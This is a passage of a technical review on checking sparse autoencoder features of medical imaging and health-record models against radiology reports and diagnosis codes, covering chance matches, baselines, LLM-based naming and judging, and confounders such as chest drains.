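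*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous demonstration of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some components of the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

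### How good a lucky match can look

If a unit has no association with a concept, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of positive studies and $n_0$ the number of negative ones. For 50 positives and 950 negatives,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1001}{12 \times 50 \times 950}} = 0.042$$

A single unit picked in advance would therefore score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. The best of 8,192 independent units would typically be about four standard deviations from 0.5, counting units that are less active when the finding is present as well as those that are more active. That gives a score of about 0.67 (0.5 + 4 × 0.042).

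| Positive studies | Negative studies | Standard deviation | Best of 8,192 units by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.042 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.030 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 14,950 | 0.041 | 0.66 |
| 750 | 14,250 | 0.011 | 0.54 |

Chance matches are mainly a problem for rare findings, because adding 14,000 negative studies hardly reduces them if the number of positives stays at 50. Searching for more concepts also makes chance matches more likely. With 200 concepts that each have 50 positives, the best pair would reach about 0.71 by chance.

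These figures are a rough guide, because real units are not independent and many SAE features are zero in most studies. If a feature is zero in 90% of studies, its agreement score varies by chance only about half as much as the formula predicts. Repeated scans of the same patients increase the variation. If the 1,000 studies were really 200 patients with five nearly identical scans each, the standard deviation would be about 0.09 instead of 0.04.

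### Guarding against lucky matches

The best protection against lucky matches is to choose the unit on one set of patients and score it on another. A unit that reached 0.67 by luck will score about 0.5 on average in new patients, while a real match should keep most of its score. The same applies to anything else researchers choose by score, such as the pooling method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose among text classifiers on one set of examples and scored the winner on another. They warn that choosing on the test examples could have made sparse autoencoders look better than the alternatives when they were not.

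Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, held back all CT and MRI scans from three of ten institutions, which also tests whether a result carries over to other hospitals.

Splitting the patients leaves fewer positives for scoring. Half of the 1,000 studies would contain about 25 positives, which raises the standard deviation to 0.06. Researchers can swap the two halves and average the scores, but each half may select a different unit, in which case the average describes the search rather than any one unit.

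The next step is to correct for the number of pairs tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 8,192 units and 200 concepts there are 1.6 million pairs, so the usual 0.05 becomes 0.00000003, and a pair with 50 positives and 950 negatives needs an AUROC of about 0.73 to pass. If the researchers have already chosen one unit per concept using data from other patients, only 200 tests remain and the required AUROC drops to about 0.65. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false matches among the reported matches, which suits a large catalogue of units where a few errors are tolerable.

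A match can pass these corrections and still be weak. With 750 positives among 15,000 studies, an AUROC of 0.55 would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 8,192 units, but the unit would be almost useless for finding patients.

Scores also need confidence intervals, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get them. A program randomly draws as many patients as in the original set, with replacement, and recalculates the score using all the studies of each patient drawn. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Drawing individual studies instead would treat five studies of one patient as if they came from five patients, which would make the interval too narrow.

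### Baselines and what they rule out

A match that replicates in new patients can still have a trivial explanation. In one test by Kantamneni and colleagues, a single SAE feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature mainly responded to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts.

Baselines help detect agreement that doesn't reflect a real match. Each repeats the comparison without something a real match should depend on, for example by using another patient's report or an untrained model.

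| Baseline | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Reports shuffled among all patients | The match is luck |
| Reports shuffled within each hospital and age group | The unit only distinguishes hospitals or age groups |
| The same list of common findings for every patient | The score is high because the findings are common |
| Raw neurons | The model's own neurons match just as well as SAE features |
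| The same model with random weights | The pattern is already in the input, and training added nothing |
| A predictor that sees only age, sex and scanner | The unit has no information beyond these basic facts |

To run the shuffled-report baseline, researchers give each patient's reports to another patient, repeat the entire search and record the best score, doing this $B$ times. If $b$ of the shuffles score at least as high as the real reports, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05 if none scores as high as the real reports, since 1/21 is 0.048. Moving whole reports preserves which findings tend to occur together, and the method doesn't require the units to be independent.

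Shuffling reports among all patients also breaks any link between a unit and the reports that exists only because both vary by hospital. Suppose that hospitals A and B each contribute 500 studies, with 100 pneumothoraces at A and 10 at B. A unit that responds only to a marker that A's scanner prints on the image will be active for all of A's studies and none of B's. Its AUROC is 0.73, far above what it gets when reports are shuffled among all 1,000 studies. When reports are shuffled only within each hospital, A still has 100 positives and B still has 10, so the AUROC stays at exactly 0.73. Because the unit matches the real reports no better than these shuffled ones, its AUROC reflects only the difference in pneumothorax rates between the hospitals.

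As a related baseline, Wesp and colleagues used the average similarity of the organs shown in random sets of ten images. They compared this with the similarity of the organs in the ten images that most activated each SAE feature. Among the finest-grained features, 71% beat the random average for one model and 66% for another. If each feature's ten images were chosen at random, perhaps close to half of the features would still beat that average, so these results are weaker evidence than they may seem.

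The fixed list matters most for scores that reward common findings. If 60% of reports mention a lung opacity, answering "yes" for every patient gives an F1 of 0.75 but an AUROC of only 0.5. Haque and colleagues' score, which measures how many of the concepts named for a scan appear in its report, also rewards common findings.

Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *RadMatch* compares report-writing models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests of CT models, the model made significantly more clinically important errors than the template. Merlin, the model whose image encoder Haque and colleagues analyzed, mentioned a hysterectomy in 84% of the reports it wrote for one dataset, and in 86% of those for patients whose real report described a prostate.

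Comparisons between SAE features and raw neurons should account for how many of each there are. In the protein model that Simon and Zou studied, at most 46 neurons per layer clearly matched a known concept, compared with 2,548 SAE features. But each layer had only 320 neurons and 10,420 features, so the shares were about 14% and 24%. The neurons also covered only 15 concepts, about a tenth as many as the features. Luck alone gives a larger pool only a small advantage. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, the best of 768 meaningless units would reach about 0.64 and the best of 8,192 about 0.67, a much smaller difference than the 0.10 gap in CADENCE.

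A predictor based on age, sex and scanner is easy to train and often informative, since many findings become more common with age and portable scanners are used mostly for very sick patients. Wesp and colleagues found SAE features that seemed to represent demographics and the type of scan. If a unit and the predictor have the same AUROC, the unit might still be responding to the finding. A better test is to add the unit to the predictor and see whether the combination does better on new patients than the predictor alone.

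### What models with random weights can do

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model read the text that activated each feature most and described the feature. Using only that description, it then judged whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature.

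For the largest model, these judgements were about as accurate with random weights as with trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. In smaller models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

The likely reason is that a random network still converts the same word into similar numbers each time. An SAE can then find a feature for that word, and such a feature is easy to describe and check. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. They conclude that this kind of score cannot show whether SAEs find anything meaningful in trained models.

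Comparing units with independent labels, as researchers do with reports, seems to separate trained and random models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compares trained and random versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs from the trained model were only slightly better on a description test, but much better at detecting labelled concepts such as a person's profession. Even so, a classifier applied directly to the random model's activations was 84% accurate, compared with 94% for the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar comparison using the raw dimensions of three language models, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68 for random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 for trained ones. A sensible AUROC baseline for a trained unit can therefore be well above 0.5.

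In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones when some parts were fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from them. Their descriptions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and a single feature detected labelled concepts with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72 (guessing would give 0.50). The comparison somewhat favors the random versions, because the best of them could still adjust each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees. But accuracy was still 0.65 in one setting with a completely random encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active.

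Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This differs from chance in the AUROC calculation because a random direction that happens to line up with a concept in a trained model will keep detecting it in new patients. Splitting the data therefore does not reveal such a match, but comparing the SAE with one that has random directions does. Another check is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and see whether the same feature recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAE features from a random version of the language model GPT-2 also got high description scores, but they did not recur across training runs.

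Medical images seem to be less prone to this problem than text. Wesp and colleagues found that SAE features from BiomedParse, a medical image model, recognized anatomy with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 when the model had random weights, while the full activations of two trained models reached about 0.91. The SAEs reconstructed the random model's activations about as well as those of the trained models, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. The dataset covered normal anatomy and excluded disease, so the gap for clinical findings could be smaller or larger. A bright metal device, for instance, might be easy to detect even with random weights.

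Models of hospital records are probably closer to language models. Their inputs include codes for drugs and tests, so a random network that only preserves the code for insulin would have a unit that matches diabetes quite well. Simon and Zou found something similar in a protein model. With shuffled weights, the model had no features that matched the known biological concepts, but it had hundreds that matched individual amino acids, the letters of its input.

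### Comparing SAE features with simple classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features detect known concepts better than a model's raw activations do. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and mostly used Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They compared classifiers that combined 16 or 128 SAE features with logistic regression and four other standard methods that used the raw activations. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data and tested it on new examples, once with the SAE classifiers included and once without.

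Including the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average AUROC when there was plenty of data and made no meaningful difference when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

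The choice of baseline made a large difference. The SAE classifiers won 19.6% of the tasks when they could use every word of a text and the alternatives could use only the last one. This fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the alternatives a good way to combine the words. Taking the maximum of each dimension suits SAE features but worked poorly for raw dimensions, so a medical comparison that pools both this way may be unfair to the raw dimensions.

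Rare findings, wrong labels and changes between hospitals are all common in medicine, so these results probably carry over to some extent. But the researchers corrupted labels at random, while errors in reports follow radiologists' habits.

It is useful to compare a pneumothorax unit with a logistic regression trained on all the activations in the same layer, using the same patients. If the regression reaches 0.95 on new patients and the best unit only 0.70, the layer has much more information about pneumothorax than the unit captures. If both reach 0.70, the layer probably has little information about pneumothorax that a simple classifier can use, and searching for a better unit there is unlikely to help.

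## Naming units in words and checking the names against reports

A search for the unit that best matches a concept such as "pneumothorax" can only find units for concepts that someone thought to extract. To learn what the thousands of other features in a dictionary respond to, researchers can instead name each unit and then check the name against reports on new patients.

Naming units before testing them against reports makes chance matches less likely. The best of thousands of meaningless units can reach a fairly high AUROC by luck. A unit already named "pneumothorax" using other patients' data has only one chance to match by luck, although a few among thousands of named units will still pass.

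### Two ways to find a name

The cheaper method needs a model that places images and text in a common space, so that a scan showing ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and the word "ascites" get similar lists of numbers. If an SAE reconstructs the image's list, each feature's direction lies in the same space, and researchers can compare it with every term in a vocabulary:

$$\hat{t}_j = \arg\max_{t_i}\ \frac{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{e}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_j\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{e}_i\rVert}$$

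- $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, which is column $j$ of the decoder.
- $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the list of numbers that the text half of the model gives for term $t_i$.
- The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
- $\hat{t}_j$, the name of the feature, is the term with the highest similarity.

Matching each feature to its nearest term takes seconds, and nobody has to look at a scan or a report. But every feature gets a name, even if no term fits. Suppose one feature has a similarity of 0.6 to "ascites", and another, which responds to motion blur, has a similarity of 0.1 to its nearest term, "hernia". The second feature would still be named "hernia". Requiring a minimum similarity would help, but the minimum is hard to choose because images and text don't always line up well in the common space. *MedSAE* tries to reduce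 this mismatch by subtracting the average of each kind of input before training the SAE.

The other method is to have an LLM read the reports of studies that strongly activate the unit, as Holland and colleagues did in *Glyph*.

1. Find the studies whose activation is in the top quarter of the feature's positive activations, and pick 20 at random.
2. Pick another 20 in which the feature is inactive or nearly so.
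3. Give both groups of reports to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, and ask for one sentence on what characterizes the first group.

The inactive group is there because abdominal CT reports have a lot in common. The prompt's instructions are to find something that more than 80% of the active group share and that is unusual in other patients, and to avoid statements such as the absence of bowel obstruction, which are too common to be useful.

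This method doesn't need a common space for images and text, but it can only name things that reports mention. It also names a unit after whatever the patients share, which could be a treatment rather than a disease. If most of the 20 patients have both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, the LLM has to guess which one the unit responds to, or name both.

### Scoring a name on new studies

*Detection scoring* is the usual test of a name. Researchers collect new studies, half that strongly activate the unit and half that do not activate it at all. An LLM gets the name and the reports, but not the activations, and predicts which studies activate the unit.

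Here are some possible results for a pneumothorax unit, with 100 active and 100 inactive studies.

| Name, or behaviour of the LLM | Active studies accepted | Inactive studies accepted | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumothorax" | 85 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| "Abnormal chest X-ray" | 100 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| The LLM accepts every study | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The LLM flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

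Vague names can get a high F1. "Abnormal chest X-ray" would pass a cutoff of 0.75 despite 60 false alarms, because it misses none of the active studies. An LLM that accepts everything already gets an F1 of 0.67, so that is the baseline to beat, rather than 0.50.

Holland and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the LLM that exactly half of the reports belonged to the active group. If it follows the instruction, precision, recall and accuracy are equal, and a vague name has no advantage. They required an accuracy of at least 75% on 20 active and 20 inactive studies, which random guessing would reach for only about one name in 500. But the small sample makes individual results imprecise, since a measured accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 86%.

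Random inactive studies often make the test too easy. Most patients have neither a pneumothorax nor a chest drain, so the names "pneumothorax" and "chest drain" would score about the same on these studies. To distinguish the two names, the test must include patients who have a drain but no air left around the lung.

Studies with weak activations are usually missing from the test, though they can show that a feature's name is too narrow. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs to explain searches of medical literature. A question about how kidney stones affect quality of life activated features named "quality of life" and "kidney stones", but also one named "pandemic impact", a little under half as strongly. That feature probably responds to the impact of many things, only some of which its name covers.

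Wesp and colleagues used a multiple-choice test instead. MedGemma, a medical model from Google that reads both images and text, described the scans that most activated each feature. In a separate run, it ranked five descriptions by how well they fit the same scans. It put the right one first for 83 of 100 features of one image model and 70 of 100 of another, where guessing would give 20. These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers had selected the 100 features whose scans showed the most consistent anatomy and took the wrong descriptions from randomly chosen other features. The test also reused the scans that each description was based on, so it did not measure whether a description predicts activations on new scans.

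### MedConcept: names from the nearest term

Haque and colleagues named each SAE feature after the nearest term in their list of UMLS terms and synonyms, then had an LLM compare the names with reports. They used Merlin, which turns a whole abdominal CT scan into one list of numbers and has a matching text encoder. They trained one SAE on Merlin Plus (25,494 scans) and another on AbdomenAtlas 3.0 (9,262 scans from 17 public datasets).

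The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was given as many features as the vocabulary has terms, so that each feature would match exactly one concept. But the naming rule assigns a term to each feature separately, so several features can get the same term while other terms go unused.

For every scan, the researchers listed the names of its most active features and gave each name to MedGemma together with the scan's report. MedGemma returned one of these verdicts:

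- *Aligned*: the report supports the concept.
- *Unaligned*: the report contradicts the concept or gives no support for it.
- *Uncertain*: the report is too ambiguous to decide.

A scan's Aligned score is the share of its names judged Aligned, and its Aligned, Uncertain and Unaligned scores add up to 1. On Merlin Plus, the median Aligned score for the 25 strongest names was about 0.30 to 0.35, so a typical report supported about 8 of the 25. Uncertain scores were mostly below 0.1, so more than half of the names on a typical scan were Unaligned. On AbdomenAtlas, the median Aligned score was below 0.1, or at most 2 names in 25, and the median Unaligned score was above 0.8.

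Extending the list from 25 to 35 names lowered the Aligned score somewhat on Merlin Plus. This suggests that the names of strongly active features are better supported, although those features might just represent more common findings.

Some of the low scores must come from reports omitting findings, since the Unaligned verdict covers both reports that rule out an enlarged spleen and reports that never mention the spleen. But for omissions to explain the whole result on Merlin Plus, reports would have to mention only about a third of the concepts that the features correctly detect. That fraction is low but not implausible, since chest X-ray reports can mention as small a share of enlarged hearts.

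The same explanation would require AbdomenAtlas reports to mention fewer than one in ten. Haque and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap between the datasets to differences in how much the reports contain and how radiologists wrote them. But each dataset also had its own SAE, so the features and their names differed too. Running a single SAE on both datasets would show how much of the gap comes from the reports.

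Wrong names could explain a large part of both results. A feature that responds to the scanner or to the patient's build still gets an abdominal term, which the report will rarely support. In scans with mid-range scores, many of the unsupported names were procedural details or rare findings, as expected if features sometimes lie close to an obscure term by chance. In the lowest-scoring scans, the names were often general descriptions such as "patchy" or "hyperdense", which are hard to check against any report.

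Haque and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that the naming depends on how well Merlin aligns images with text. They don't report a shuffled-report baseline, which would show how much of the apparent support comes from findings that are common across patients. Radiologists could also check a sample of Unaligned names against the scans. If the named finding is visible, the report omitted it. Otherwise, either the name is wrong or the feature activated incorrectly.

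### MAIRA-2: names for almost every feature

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Microsoft, is the most complete attempt at naming units. It studies MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Besides the current image, MAIRA-2 can take as input a side view, the reason for the examination, and the patient's previous image and report.

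Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on activations from a middle layer of a medical model, using 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4o then named each feature from 50 examples, half with strong activations and half with none. For detection scoring, it received 200 examples from other patients. GPT-4o saw only text, with a placeholder for each image, because the researchers doubted that it could read chest X-rays reliably.

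Nearly all the features (99.5%) were named and scored, so the results aren't limited to features that scored well. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) were below 0.5.

The good names covered clinical findings, devices and habits of writing. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes had an F1 of about 0.95, and one for a winding or calcified aorta scored 0.89. Another, which responded to the word "however" when it introduced a possible problem, scored 0.93. Poor names were mostly generic. For example, 17 features were all described as a comparison of current and previous images, with an F1 of 0.50.

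Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the names tended to be too broad. One feature was active on 87% of the sampled text and image positions, and its name described detailed comparison with earlier images. It had an F1 of 0.67, the same score an LLM would get on a balanced test by accepting every example.

The 98% of features without good names may still mean something, because a text-only LLM can't name a feature that responds to something visible in the image but not mentioned in the report. Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o the findings section as a description of the image, but this did not increase the number of well-named features, possibly because many examples already contained part of that section. They also found that they had accidentally reversed the order of the SAE's nested groups of features, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

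A good score does not establish that a feature responds to the image. During the analysis, MAIRA-2's input included the real findings section, supplied word by word as in training, so a feature could respond to the words "chest tube" without responding to a tube in the image. GPT-4o would still name the feature correctly, and new reports would confirm the name, because the feature's activation and the judge's decision would both depend on the same text. To test whether the feature responds to the image, researchers would have to measure its activation before the model processes any of the report.

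The researchers also tested whether the features control what MAIRA-2 writes. They multiplied a feature's direction by 10 and added it to the layer's activations at every position while the model generated a report. GPT-4o compared the new report with the original and gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for how much the named concept had changed and how much everything else had changed.

The researchers steered 67 features on 7,906 studies, choosing features with good names and adding some they expected to steer well. Even so, unwanted changes were more common than intended ones. The best feature changed only the intended concept in 11.3% of reports. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not noticeably change.

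In one case with a normal-sized heart and clear pleura, adding the feature for pleural effusion produced "a small left pleural effusion" in the report, along with a new mention of atelectasis, which often accompanies an effusion. More surprisingly, adding a feature for notifying doctors by telephone introduced a pneumothorax and a second effusion into a report, but no mention of a telephone call. This may be because radiologists phone doctors about findings like a new pneumothorax.

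Some failures are unavoidable, because steering can't add an effusion to a report that already describes effusions on both sides. Others may result from the steering method or the chosen strength. Still, a name that predicts when a feature is active is a poor guide to what happens when someone turns the feature up.

*MedSAE* avoids the text-only problem by showing MedGemma the X-rays. It tests MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, on images from CheXpert. MedGemma named each SAE feature from the images that most activated it, then tried to use the name to pick out the activating images in a balanced set. Its accuracy was close to or above 70% for 21 different names, compared with two names for MedCLIP's raw dimensions.

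The SAE produced 21 named units and the raw dimensions produced two, but the SAE had 16 times as many units. About 30% of its features were dead, which leaves roughly 5,700. If the researchers tested them all, they named about 0.4% of the live features, about the same share as two of the 512 raw dimensions. The SAE gives more named units in total, which is useful, but the proportion named is not obviously higher.

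Many of the names also combine several findings. One feature's name lists a severe right-sided pneumothorax, air under the skin, and "multiple lines/tubes in place". The name's 73% accuracy doesn't show which of these the feature responds to.

### Glyph: features that reports don't explain

Holland and colleagues compared features from the same patients' abdominal CT scans, the reports on those scans, and laboratory results. Each kind of data had its own model and SAE, and the image model was again Merlin. The researchers tried to name only the 397 of 4,285 features that were associated with at least one of 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan.

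The names of 88.6% of the report features passed the detection test. This is unsurprising because the LLM read the same text that produced the activations. Most names also passed elsewhere, with 76.6% passing at a community hospital and 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic. The names of 52.5% of the image features passed.

The 52.5% is far above the 1.8% for MAIRA-2, but the two figures measure different things. Holland and colleagues had already selected features that predict disease, and each feature had one activation for a whole scan, whereas a feature in MAIRA-2 could be active on a single word. The 52.5% is also consistent with the low scores in MedConcept, which used the same model, Merlin. If an LLM that reads the reports can't find a working name for almost half of a selected group of features, matching each feature to the nearest vocabulary term is unlikely to do better across all features.

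The claim that radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the image features seems to rest on the same test. A feature can fail this test because the reports omit the finding, but also because the feature mixes several findings or the LLM missed the pattern. Some names that passed also combined two or more distinct findings.

A feature that the LLM fails to name may still reflect a visible finding. The LLM found no working name in the reports for feature I76, but the feature was associated with later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, and it was unusually close to laboratory features for inflammation, cholesterol and albumin. This prompted radiologists to look at the scans, where they saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The link with infection is medically plausible, because a blocked bowel can let bacteria through its wall.

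If the radiologists are right, a check against reports alone would have dismissed a feature with a clear clinical meaning. Reports seem unlikely to leave out severe distension, so perhaps they described it in too many ways ("ileus", "obstruction", "dilated loops") for the LLM to detect one pattern in 20 reports. The new name also needs testing, because the radiologists looked at scans that strongly activated the feature, and people are good at finding something in common among 20 pictures. A simple test would be to mix strongly activating scans with inactive ones and ask other radiologists, who don't know which are which, to mark those with distended bowel.

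Another image feature, I87, still has no proper name. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature. The researchers traced it to the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine by covering small cubes of the scan and measuring how far the activation fell. It was more active in patients without a gallbladder, but that did not explain its associations with the diagnoses.

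### What Glyph's confounder adjustment tests

A named feature may predict a disease only because it accompanies something else. Ascites is associated with later liver cancer, for example, but cirrhosis causes both. Holland and colleagues adjusted for such confounders with a method called *double machine learning*, based on the model

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid T, W)}{1 - P(Y=1 \mid T, W)} = \theta T + r(W)$$

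- $Y$ is 1 if the patient later gets the diagnosis.
- $T$ is the feature's activation.
- $W$ is the set of possible confounders: age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use, plus up to ten other features strongly associated with the same diagnosis.
- $r(W)$ is the part of the risk that the confounders explain.
- $\theta$ is the effect that remains for the feature, and $e^{\theta}$ is the adjusted odds ratio.

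One set of machine learning models estimates $r(W)$, and another predicts the activation from the confounders. The method then tests whether the unpredicted part of the activation is still related to the diagnosis. For each patient's scan, it uses models trained on other scans, so they can't memorize the answer.

Of the 4,463 associations that were significant before adjustment, 1,198 (26.8%) remained significant afterward. For the image feature for ascites, 14 of 68 associations remained, and for the report feature for cirrhosis, 6 of 9 associations with liver disease remained.

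The result depends on which confounders are in $W$. The researchers left out any feature that had a correlation of 0.35 or more with the tested feature, since it might be another version of the same finding or a consequence of it. This rule can also remove a real confounder. When they tested an image feature for an enlarged spleen, the rule excluded the underlying liver disease, and the feature's association with liver cancer remained. In a separate analysis that adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings, the association became weaker.

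A feature's name isn't shown to be correct just because the feature's associations survive adjustment. "Ascites" may be a good name for a feature that lost most of its associations, and I87 kept 52 of its 96 associations even though it has no name.

### Health records and diagnosis codes

Models of hospital records often have no radiology report to compare with, so researchers use diagnosis codes instead, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* applies SAEs to a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, and uses an LLM to describe the features. The features divide medicine differently from ICD, and some seem to correspond to whole syndromes, but their activations still align with held-out ICD-based diagnoses.

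Both results can be true at once. A feature for patients on dialysis would activate for many people with codes for kidney failure, anemia or high potassium, but it would match each code only moderately well. A researcher who judged it only against ICD codes would call it a mediocre kidney failure feature, although "patient on dialysis" describes it exactly. The same can happen with concepts from reports, so a middling score against every concept on a list is a reason to try naming the unit from the examples that activate it.

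Names based on patient records can also reflect how hospitals keep those records. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) made description cards for 7,712 features of a model of patients' disease histories and found recording artifacts as well as clinical patterns. They compared each feature with baselines for the same diagnoses. Without these baselines, a feature that responds only to diabetes codes might get a name that includes kidney disease, because many people with diabetes also have kidney disease.

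### Errors of LLM judges

All of these scores depend on an LLM reading reports correctly. The LLM may treat an unmentioned finding as ruled out, or accept "ascites" because the report describes cirrhosis. It may also misread negations, as could the language model that Born and colleagues used to check links.

The judge's instructions can also cause errors. Bouzid and colleagues asked their steering judge how far the rest of the report "stayed unchanged", but defined a score of 0 as no change. The prompt's ten worked examples probably made the intended meaning clear, and the published scores look sensible, but nobody would notice a misunderstanding from the average scores alone.

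Using the same model to name a unit and to test the name is also risky. If MedGemma mistakes skin folds for pneumothorax, it may name a skin-fold unit "pneumothorax" and then correctly pick out the scans with skin folds, which would give the wrong name a high score. Using a judge from a different developer makes this less likely, though two models can make the same mistake.

Small error rates matter most when true support is rare. Let $q$ be the share of names that the judge accepts, $s$ the share of truly supported names that it accepts, and $f$ the share of unsupported names that it accepts by mistake. The true share of supported names is then

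$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If we assume $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the $q$ of 0.32 on Merlin Plus gives a true share of 0.28, so the judge's errors change the estimate only slightly. On AbdomenAtlas, where $q$ was below 0.1, an $f$ of 0.08 could account for nearly the whole score.

Estimating $s$ and $f$ requires clinicians to judge a sample of names and reports without seeing the LLM's verdicts. The sample should include many names the LLM accepted and many it rejected, weighted afterwards to match their real proportions. If the LLM wrongly accepts 16 of 200 unsupported names, $f$ is probably between 5% and 13%. Researchers need to repeat this for each dataset, because an LLM that is accurate on long reports may be less accurate on short ones.

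Some checks need no clinicians. Researchers can add a sentence such as "No ascites" to a report that doesn't mention ascites and see whether the verdict changes as it should. They can also give each unit another unit's name and repeat the detection test. If the scores barely fall, the names are too general to distinguish the units. If the judge quotes the sentence behind each verdict, a program can confirm that the sentence is in the report, and a person can then check the verdict in a few seconds.

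Researchers do not need an LLM judge when a unit's name corresponds to a common finding. If a unit is named "pleural effusion", they can score it by AUROC against report-derived effusion labels, whose error rates they have already measured.

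## High agreement without clinical meaning

The pneumothorax unit with an AUROC of 0.88 is active in 80 of the 100 studies whose reports affirm a pneumothorax, and in 40 of the other 900. Suppose a radiologist reviews the scans and finds a chest drain in all 120 that activate the unit and in none of the other 880. The 40 patients with a drain but no reported pneumothorax might have it because of fluid around the lung, or because the air has already gone.

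The unit is a perfect drain detector. Splitting the patients by drain shows what is left of its match with pneumothorax.

| Patients | Report affirms pneumothorax | Report does not | Studies that activate the unit | AUROC (on/off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80 | 40 | All 120 | 0.50 |
| Without a drain | 20 | 860 | None | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 120 | 0.88 |

Within each group, the unit responds identically to every patient, so it doesn't separate those with a pneumothorax from those without. The 0.88 comes from comparisons between the groups. In 68,800 (80 × 860) of the 90,000 pairs of a positive and a negative study, only the positive patient has a drain, and the unit ranks these pairs correctly. Another 20,400 pairs are ties, and the unit ranks the remaining 800 incorrectly.

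Testing on new patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because doctors give new patients drains for the same reasons. Shuffling the reports wouldn't reveal it either, since drains and pneumothorax often occur together. A larger test set would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.88. A match score can't distinguish a finding from something that usually accompanies it. Telling them apart requires patients who have only one of the two, in this case the 20 untreated pneumothoraces and the 40 drains without a pneumothorax.

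A balanced test set gives those patients more weight. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a study of classifiers that rely on drains, uses test sets with equal numbers of patients in all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. On such a set, a pure drain detector has an overall AUROC of 0.5. But the rarest combination limits the size of the set. With 20 untreated pneumothoraces, the set would contain only 80 studies, and a meaningless unit could easily have an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63.

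The split also depends on accurate drain labels, but radiologists often leave devices out of their reports. If they mentioned a random 80% of drains, the "no drain" group would wrongly include 16 patients with treated pneumothoraces and 8 other patients with drains. The drain detector's AUROC in that group would then be 0.72 instead of 0.50, so it would seem to find untreated pneumothoraces even though it finds none.

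### Chest drains in published models

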